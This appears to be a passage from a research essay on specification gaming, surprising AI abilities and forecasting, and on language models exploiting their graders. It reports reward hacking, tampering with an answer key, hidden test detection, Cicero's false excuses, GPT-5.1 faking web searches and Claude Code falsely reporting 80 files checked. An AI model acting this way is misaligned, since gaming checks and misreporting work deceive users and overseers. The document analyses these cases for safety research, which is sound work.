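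Thompson deliberately left out the usual design rules to see what evolution would do with the physics of the silicon, so he foresaw that it might exploit that physics, but not the mechanism. In his tests, the circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the experiment, but its output became unsteady when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened all the laboratory windows on a cool evening. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another member of the final population was almost perfect there and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

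Bird and Layzell's own case began with an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25 kilohertz. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor. Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors, on a board whose switches could connect them in any combination. Transistors very rarely start to oscillate by chance, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere, so he also rewarded any output at all, even noise, to get evolution started. For frequencies above 60 hertz the score was

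$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the signal, $f$ is its average frequency, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, so a steady signal gets a value near 1. Below 60 hertz, only the strength counted, because Layzell did not want to mistake the 50-hertz hum of the electrical mains for an oscillation.

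Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The metal tracks of the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as an aerial.

The score missed the fluctuation because the 20 samples were only 100 microseconds apart, which made the whole measurement 2 milliseconds long. To take invented numbers, suppose a signal's frequency falls steadily from 25 to 20 kilohertz in a tenth of a second. Over that tenth of a second the fraction in the formula is 0.8. In the first 2 milliseconds, though, the frequency falls only to 24.9 kilohertz, and the fraction is 0.996, almost as good as a perfect oscillator's. A longer measurement, or several short ones spread over a second, would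 have exposed the drift. (The reward for noise was a flaw in the objective, so the radio belongs partly with the cases in the previous section.)

Layzell had excluded one outside signal, the mains hum, but the evolved circuit used another he had not thought of. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Another kept oscillating until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

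### Gaps between one system and another

Researchers sometimes train a simulator instead of programming it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained two neural networks on play from the video game Doom. One network compressed each frame, and the other predicted what would happen next. Together they served as a substitute for the game, in which a small controller could practice with less computation. In early runs, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting fireballs. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, which cannot happen in Doom.

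The predicting network was reliable in situations that resembled its training data, but it made mistakes when unusual movements led to unfamiliar ones. The search for a high score favored movements that produced helpful mistakes. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They warned that a policy that exploits these flaws looks good in the learned simulator but fails in the actual game.

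Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft II benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without the extra rewards for damage. The scores were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to win small battles. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the benchmark could control them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought the battle quite competently. Dharna and colleagues report that the team then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. The account of the behavior itself comes from Foerster's memory.

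Checks that researchers add to keep a system within limits can also have flaws. In a 2001 study of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, researchers wanted to block every mutation that made copying faster. They ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's recognizable inputs and resume afterward. The check helped these organisms spread by removing fast copiers that would have competed with them. The organisms did not need to understand that they were in a test, which is relevant to language models that recognize tests.

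The designers of one fusion experiment made the mistake of letting the controller use equipment they would not have used themselves. Researchers trained a neural network to operate the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that uses them to hold hot plasma in place. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalled in an interview that the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists at the Swiss university EPFL had not thought possible. It used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again because they feared something would break. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully. Penalizing strain might also have worked, so whether to call this a flaw in the environment or in the objective is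 partly a matter of choice.

### When a stronger search arrives

An environment with no known flaws may simply not have been searched well enough. In the dungeon game NetHack, one standard task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier learning methods often failed at this. In 2024, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an additional reward based on a language model's judgment of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far more than the researchers had expected.

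They examined the games and found that the agent stayed on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This made the agent's character hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters constantly change appearance, and eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success used only what was on the screen, so it recorded a success.

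Algorithms that researchers had previously tested on the task had not found this route. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that the language model's guidance made their agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game, but they did not establish that as the cause. Past training runs that found no flaw are weak evidence that none exists. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, 100 runs have a 90% chance of all missing it. A method that is 100 times as likely to find the flaw in any one run has a 65% chance of finding it within ten runs.

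### Whether patching converges

Developers usually patch a flaw and train again. With a fixed simulator and search method, the flaws should eventually run out, because the program is finite and each repair leaves fewer flaws if it doesn't introduce a new bug. The changes to the StarCraft boundary and the fusion controller each stopped the behavior they were meant to stop. Baker and colleagues call the possible strategies in hide-and-seek "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents would get past the sixth stage. That forecast deserves some caution because the same team had expected the agents to stop at the fourth.

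Some flaws also become harmless without a patch. Dharna and colleagues report a glitch that OpenAI researchers encountered while training agents to play Minecraft, a game in which players make tools from raw materials. By selecting an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, an agent could make the item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. Agents that started from a model of general human play got stuck on the glitch, but those that started from a model trained specifically on the first few minutes of human games did not, apparently because they could already make real tools, which led to larger rewards later.

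A repair can redirect a behavior without ending it, which is evidence that repeated repairs may not converge on an environment without exploits. In the hide-and-seek variant with food, hiders lost points for going too near the outer wall, but only after the preparation phase. When the researchers applied the penalty throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. The penalty doubled the training needed for the trick but did not prevent it. Dharna and colleagues expect an arms race between systems that find exploits and the people who close them, and argue that retraining after each discovery can't reliably rule out the next one. The NetHack case supports their view, because the flaw there surfaced when the search method changed.

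Physical systems are harder still. Bird and Layzell argue that anyone who builds a simulation decides in advance how an agent can interact with its surroundings, whereas a real circuit may respond to anything nearby that affects it. Hide-and-seek shows that programmers don't always know what they have decided, but the contrast holds because no one can list everything in a laboratory. Thompson proposed varying all the influences instead of tracking down each one. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that evolution could not rely on the peculiarities of any one chip or set of conditions. He thought there was good reason to expect this to work but did not promise it would.

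Patching also depends on somebody noticing the flaw. The StarCraft agents, the NetHack agent and the evolved radios all scored well, and researchers discovered how they earned those scores only by watching the games or connecting an oscilloscope. Dharna and colleagues doubt that people can inspect enough behavior by hand to keep up with more capable systems. They recommend automated defenses that adapt as new exploits appear, but concede that a system could also exploit the objectives of those defenses.

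## Strategies and abilities beyond what designers expected

Some systems have scored higher than expected while doing the task properly, unlike the NetHack agent, which succeeded in 40% of its attempts only because of a gap in the program that checked for success. Others have turned out to have abilities that nobody trained them for.

### Strategies that experts had ruled out

AlphaGo's move 37 broke a rule of thumb that Go players learn as children. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind explained that training can lead to such a move because the program plays against itself, tries variations and keeps the ones that work. Each discovery is tiny, but the program makes millions of them, and each builds on earlier ones.

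Silver's team saw this happen in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. During 40 days of training, it discovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which top players now study. According to a 2023 paper that Silver's colleague Marc Lanctot cites, people play better Go because of moves they learned from AI.

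The poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, partly by making bets that good players avoided. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalled that with $100 in the pot, a person might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had ignored these "overbets" because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason.

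A huge bet is hard to answer because calling is profitable only if a larger share of such bets are bluffs. If a player bets $100 into a $100 pot, an opponent who can beat only a bluff risks $100 to win $200, so calling is profitable if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If the bet is $10,000, the opponent risks $10,000 to win $10,100, and calling is profitable only if nearly half are bluffs. Brown remembered experts with the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes about whether to call. They lost the match even though his team gave them a log of all of Libratus's hands at the end of each day. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

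Strategies like these can be riskier than the ones people choose. In 2022, Meta AI built Diplodocus to play a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built a navy and left its western border open to France. Most French players didn't attack, because they thought a German navy was no threat to them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, suspects he would improve his average results by copying this opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the resulting policy will accept a risk of bad outcomes in exchange for a higher average unless the designers build risk aversion into the reward.

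### Robots that moved without their feet

In 2015, Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They used simulated evolution to build a catalogue of gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait for each combination. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground. The team had assumed this was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

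Batra and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with a simulated humanoid. The usual benchmark ends a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computation and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the good steps before it. The researchers removed the rule to see what gaits would appear. They also sorted gaits by foot contact and thought that values near zero were unreachable. The humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground.

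Both teams had asked for as many different gaits as possible, so I count these gaits as valid answers. The researchers had assumed that a walking robot has to use its feet, but an elbow gait might help a robot whose feet are broken. Dharna and colleagues class the humanoid's gait as an exploited weakness in the environment, which it would be in a test of upright walking.

### A ten-dimensional entangled state

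In Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, the physicist Mario Krenn recalled his reaction to one of his program's discoveries: "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist."

The program, MELVIN, designed experiments with photons, the particles of light. It randomly combined virtual versions of equipment in Krenn's laboratory, such as beam splitters and holograms, and calculated the quantum state that each setup would produce. If a setup produced something useful, MELVIN saved it as a building block for later designs. There were too many possible setups for people to check by hand. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a setup with 15 elements and 120 choices for each, which has about 10³¹ configurations.

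Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement. Two photons are entangled when only a shared state can describe them, so that measuring one immediately fixes the result for the other. Krenn uses colors to explain the dimension of entanglement. In two-dimensional entanglement, both photons are red or both are green. Three-dimensional entanglement adds the possibility that both are blue.

Krenn gave MELVIN two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. Any of the three possibilities for the first pair can occur with any of the three for the second, which makes nine combinations. Krenn expected that the rest of the equipment could rearrange these combinations but not add to them, so no state would have more than nine dimensions. After about 50,000 processor-hours, MELVIN had found states with 21 different entanglement structures. Twenty had nine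 dimensions or fewer, and one had ten.

The multiplication assumes that each crystal supplies one pair, which was not the case here. MELVIN had put the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a photon's path and then recombines it. All the photons could come from the first crystal or all from the second, and their paths overlapped so that nothing revealed which crystal had produced them. The two possibilities were therefore in superposition, meaning that both contributed to the final state. The photons' origin became an additional property that could be entangled, which the 3 × 3 calculation did not include.

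Zou, Wang and Mandel had demonstrated the underlying technique in 1991, but Krenn did not know about it and had not put it in the toolbox. He worked out what MELVIN had done after days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. (The accounts disagree about the date: Dharna and colleagues have Krenn setting the task in March 2014, while Scientific American has him puzzling over the printouts in early 2016.)

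Nobody had used the 1991 technique to create entanglement. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, turned MELVIN's solution into a general method that works even with photon pairs that are not entangled to begin with. In one design, crystals 1 and 2 produce horizontally polarized pairs and crystals 3 and 4 produce vertically polarized ones. The paths lead to four detectors in such a way that all four detect a photon only if crystals 1 and 2 both fire or crystals 3 and 4 both fire. Since nothing shows which of these happened, the four photons are in the state

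$$|\psi\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|HHHH\rangle + |VVVV\rangle\big)$$

where $H$ and $V$ stand for horizontal and vertical polarization. Other physicists later built a four-crystal experiment with overlapping paths on a single chip and observed the interference that the theory predicts, so MELVIN's discovery did not depend on a flaw in the simulator.

MELVIN's broad objective also helped. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* attributes the discovery to a search for many kinds of entanglement at once instead of one target state. Physicists disagree about how creative the result was. Eric Cavalcanti thinks such algorithms are still far from having truly new ideas. Aephraim Steinberg says that, to his knowledge, no human had thought of this generalization in the decades since the original experiments.

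### Language models and sudden abilities

Krenn knew what kind of result he wanted, whereas developers of a language model train it to predict text and then find out what else it can do.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) popularized giving a model a new task through its prompt, the text that the user supplies. For example, a prompt might contain three product reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth with no label. The model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is a label that fits the fourth review. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The model learns the task from the prompt alone and its parameters do not change, so the user has to supply the examples again next time.

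It is hard to tell which of these abilities should count as surprising. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists what calling an ability surprising assumes, including that the model isn't relying on memorized training data and that simpler models lack the ability. Both are difficult to check when models are trained on internet-scale data.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences. On a few-shot task, this means that models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then do much better. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues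 similarly wrote in 2022 that general improvement with scale is predictable, but particular abilities surprise even the models' designers.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure may create the jump. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, whereas the probability that a model assigns to each correct fragment of text can improve smoothly. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability $p^{10}$:

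| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises steadily down the table, but if only complete answers were scored, the scores would stay near zero and then climb rapidly. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 would probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test.

This explains many apparent jumps well, but the jumps can still be harmful. For a user who needs all ten steps, a tool that usually failed becomes one that usually works, and the same is true for someone who wants to misuse the model.

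The reply also leaves the forecasting problem mostly unsolved. A developer has to know in advance which steps to measure, and small errors in the forecast for each step become large errors for the whole task. A developer who predicts an accuracy of 0.92 per step expects 43% success on the whole task, but if the true figure is 0.98, the model will succeed 82% of the time. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that extrapolating task performance remains difficult even with carefully chosen measures. Performance on some tasks declines as models grow, and on others it declines before it improves.

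### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Developers would like to predict a large model's abilities from small, cheap ones. They can predict its error in predicting text fairly well by fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the small models' results. Performance on specific tasks is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

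Small models often score close to zero, which leaves no trend from which to predict how larger models will score. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) got around this by giving the models varying amounts of help. They showed a model either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it.

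More help also had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their law for the accuracy of a model is

$$L(C,H) = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of the computation used in training, $H$ is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the βs are constants fitted to the data. (The full version also has adjustable upper and lower limits.) If a hint helps as much as 100 times more computation, a small model's score with the hint indicates what a model trained with 100 times the computation would score without it. The researchers fit the curve to small models' scores at every level of help, then set $H$ to zero to predict how a large model will do without help.

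They tested this on a series of models using grade-school math problems. A model trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations scored 25.9%. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted that score to within 3 percentage points, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

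Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that better forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities. That seems plausible for abilities somebody has thought of, but the method needs a set of problems, along with either worked solutions or a stronger model, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has written a test for.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

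Other forecasters rely on judgment as well as trends, and recently they have mostly guessed too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, he estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

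| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
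| AI solves a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open math problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

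Todd also gives two general reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often picked a number between the faster and slower trends. He also misread low scores. On the kind of curve these tests follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so somebody who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will soon be predicting scores that are far too low.

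These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than their number suggests, because they come from the same 18 months and a single mistake about the pace of progress could explain most of them. Forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a more accurate group. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median was also about right for a test of AI research skills. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which are especially important for safety. The median forecast there was 20 points too low.

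### Why a welcome ability matters for assurance

All of these forecasts concern abilities that somebody had already listed. Assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe to release, has the same limitation. Developers test for the abilities they think a system might have, and add safeguards where the results look worrying. They don't test for abilities they haven't thought of, and can easily mistake the lack of evidence for evidence that the system doesn't have them. Sometimes a test reveals such an ability by chance, as when Claude 3 Opus remarked during a memory test that somebody might be testing it.

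Test conditions can also hide an ability. The standard humanoid benchmark stops as soon as the robot falls, so researchers who used only that benchmark would never have seen that it could keep moving on its hips after a fall.

Safeguards have the same weakness, because people design them for the behavior they expect. Cicero, which Meta AI built in 2022 to play the full game of Diplomacy, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Meta designed its messages to match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. But Zijlstra noticed that it stopped writing to players it was about to betray, because a second filter rejected honest messages that would have hurt its position. If its plans still involved working with a player it had let down, it would quite often apologize and say that it hadn't seen the player's message in time. He presumes it learned this from human games,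 where people often say it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't repeat it to the same player. Meta's safeguard didn't prevent this false claim about the past because it covered statements about future moves.

A useful ability may need testing more urgently than a useless one, because people will start to rely on it. A model that improves from 11% to 82% on a ten-step task has become worth using, but it still fails almost one time in five. If the developers didn't expect the improvement, they probably haven't studied when the model fails or how much harm those failures could do.

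## Language models that exploit their graders

Developers who post-train a language model want answers that are true, useful and complete, but they can't measure those qualities directly across the huge number of answers that training produces. They use a grader to score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

Language models have exploited three kinds of grader: learned models of human approval, sets of automated tests, and other language models that read and judge their answers.

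### A learned model of human approval

People can't read every answer, so developers ask them to rank a sample and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each text a number $r$. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers text A to text B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A leads by one point, there is a 73% chance that a person would choose it. Once the reward model is ready, its scores replace people's choices.

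While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally overtrained a GPT model to maximize its score from a reward model for positive sentiment. According to Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case from a 2022 blog post, the model learned to steer stories toward a wedding party. It did so for every prompt the testers tried, all of which came from a collection of fiction. The transition usually made sense in the plot, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

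There are two guesses about why weddings won. Dharna and colleagues think the people who ranked the texts probably favored wedding stories consistently. Christiano suspected the reward model, a weak predictor of sentiment that was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to a wedding being positive and only 90% to a promotion. The wedding story then gets the higher score even if people like both stories equally. The behavior fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

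Christiano also explained that the reward model scored the sentiment of the continuation, so the same ending scored highest however the story began.

"Too hard" can be made precise. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from the original model, $\pi_0$. If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy that does best overall produces a text $y$ with probability

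$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 1,000 of the original model's stories ends at a wedding, and that those stories score one point more than the others. Training raises the share of wedding endings to 0.3% with β = 1, and to 96% with β = 0.1. The reward model is the same in both cases, so a small quirk in a grader that has little effect under light training can dominate the output under heavy training.

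### Tests that a program can run

For code and mathematics, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the result. They then don't have to guess what people like, but a test covers only the cases someone included in it.

*SimHack* (2026), a study of how reward hacking spreads during training, includes a very short example. The programming task was to find the smallest number of steps needed to turn one letter on a screen into $n$ letters, using only "copy all" and "paste". The correct answer is the sum of the prime factors of $n$, so 12 letters (2 × 2 × 3) take 7 steps. One model's program returned 0 if $n$ was 1, and otherwise returned $n$. This is correct for 1, 4 and every prime number, and wrong for all other numbers. The program would pass a careless set of tests that tried only 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7.

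The researchers estimated how much rewarding a hack on one problem would increase hacking on others, and this problem ranked second. The ranking did not simply follow how often models cheated on each problem, so a developer who looks only for the most frequent hacks could miss those that lead to hacking on other problems.

A shortcut can also give the right output every time. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an attempt to train GPT-5 to write kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) to replace the standard ones. The researchers identified six types of hack. In one, the model's code simply called the standard operation it was supposed to replace. In another, the code also passed the result through a custom kernel that copied it unchanged. A third type used custom kernels to add zero or multiply by one. Testing the output can't catch any of these three,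 because the standard operation produces the correct output. A rule that the program must contain a custom kernel would stop the first type but not the other two.

Sometimes the answer is already on the computer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models working on software tasks recovered the correct code from the project's version history, from leftover build folders and from cached copies of packages. In one early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. It follows from these two figures that an attempt that copied the answer was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't:

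$$\frac{0.4284/0.1233}{0.5716/0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

With an advantage that large, copying would probably have spread if the researchers had left the answers there. They removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files against tampering. (Models have also broken out of restricted test environments to look for a benchmark's answers.)

Even an accurate test of the final answer can reward the wrong method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science questions, conjectures that this is why models asked to derive an answer instead guess one and check whether it fits. If only the final answer counts, giving up scores zero, while a guess that is right 5% of the time scores 0.05 on average. A correct guess also earns the same reward as a correct derivation. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this is the cause, and they suggest a controlled training experiment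 to test it.

### FunSearch and the altered answer key

FunSearch, introduced by Google DeepMind in 2023, shows that a grader can be exploited even if nobody trains the language model against it. The model writes small programs, an automatic scorer runs them, and the system keeps the best ones for the model to modify. The system selects among programs, much as the evolutionary searches of the 1990s did.

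FunSearch's main target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. It helped the team make the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team hadn't expected it to do so well, because the language models they used were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem.

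Novikov also described how FunSearch's programs got high scores without solving the problem. Some returned complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary decimals. Others changed their own inputs or the global variables, or triggered edge cases in the scoring by returning vectors with identical entries. In some tasks, the scorer compared a program's output with a correct answer stored in memory. FunSearch found that answer and changed it to something easier to match.

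The search could have found this trick by chance, without any intent to cheat, as an evolutionary algorithm found the radio. The scorer and the program evidently shared memory that the program could write to. Running the two separately should prevent this, but not the exploit with complex numbers. Novikov thinks reward hacking is especially likely when a language model is asked for code, because the scorer has to run whatever the model writes.

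The account of these hacks relies on Novikov's testimony, but anyone can verify the cap set result by checking that no three points in the proposed set lie on a line.

### Measurements of o3 and later models

By 2025, reward hacking had appeared in models that developers had already released. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported it in evaluations of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Some of the clearest cases were on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks.

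A participant in an AI safety course later spent a week repeating part of this work and published the results as *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*. On a task to optimize a training program, o3 reward hacked in all 10 runs. Clarifying the instructions made no difference. Adding an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to 3 out of 10.

Ten runs is a small sample, and a language model decided which runs were hacks. Still, if the true hacking rate had been below 74%, the chance of ten hacks in a row would have been less than one in twenty. The drop from ten to three is also unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that o3 could make a genuine attempt at the task and that the wording affected whether it did. The participant also found signs that o3 recognized it was being tested, so it is harder to know how it would have behaved for an ordinary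 user.

The 2025 findings left open whether reinforcement learning causes the problem or whether models trained with it are just more capable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) addressed this by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. Both models used tools to complete the same multi-step tasks, such as processing data, reconstructing files or making a program faster. R1-Zero, whose post-training consisted of reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes substantially more often than V3.

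The difference in cheating between DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero is strong evidence that the type of post-training matters, though it doesn't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate sample answers but skipped that stage for R1-Zero, so part of the difference may come from imitation making V3 more honest. Cheating rates also vary widely among current models, most of which have had a lot of reinforcement learning, so developers' other choices must matter too.

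### Another language model as the grader

Developers increasingly use language models to make judgments that no simple script can, such as whether an essay is clear or what skills a puzzle requires. The text these models read can mislead them.

Pourcel and colleagues built ACES to produce a varied collection of programming puzzles. One language model, the generator, received a list of skills and wrote a puzzle that was supposed to need them. A second model, the labeler, read the code and listed the skills the puzzle actually needed. The system filed each puzzle in a slot based on those labels and was designed to fill as many slots as possible.

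In one experiment, the researchers started the collection with only three puzzles. Dharna and colleagues report that the generator began to put a detailed comment at the top of its code, listing skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The code below was often a simple script unrelated to those skills. The labeler copied the skills from the comment, so most of the slots filled up and the collection looked far more varied than it was. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labeler only the code.

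Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying. It may instead have written a comment about tree traversal because it had been asked for a puzzle on that topic, and then failed to write code to match. Because of the labeler's mistake, the puzzle counted as a success and the system stored it. Nothing in the account rules out this explanation, and the damage to the collection would have been the same.

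Mikayel Samvelyan, who also worked on the StarCraft II benchmark, saw a similar problem in Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A classifier estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Some of these prompts worked, but others were so unlike ordinary text that the classifier labeled safe responses to them as unsafe. The archive of saved prompts filled up with attacks that didn't work. Samvelyan's team switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them one at a time, and found it harder to fool.

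A grader that is too lenient can also disrupt training. In the training runs that *Maco-RL* describes, a language model graded some of the tasks and didn't penalize invalid tool use enough, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. The researchers added stricter checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt with a score of zero as soon as it made a malformed tool call. Training then stayed stable for the 100 steps they report. They made several changes at once, so it isn't clear how much the lenient grader contributed to the collapses.

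### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which could use a web browser while answering questions in ChatGPT. In some conversations it used the browser as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). A user who thought the model had searched the web would reasonably trust its answer more.

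OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior the company had tracked in the GPT-5 series.

Williams and colleagues classify the behavior as a new form of reward hacking, which implies that something in training rewarded it, but they don't identify the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a motive. Perhaps the model had to cite the pages it found in a real search but didn't have to cite anything for a sum. Or the grader may have given credit for using the browser without checking whether that had helped, in which case doing a sum would be about the easiest way to get credit. Developers would need to check that answers have the sources they need if the first explanation is right,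 and stop giving credit for tool use alone if the second is.

Calculator hacking continued after GPT-5.1. In their post-release samples, Williams and colleagues found it in about 11 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and about 35 with GPT-5.4.

### Work reported as finished

Agents sometimes report work they haven't done, which can be more serious than falsely claiming to have searched. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to Fortune. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check 80 files one by one, report any problems and repair those it could. Claude said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11.

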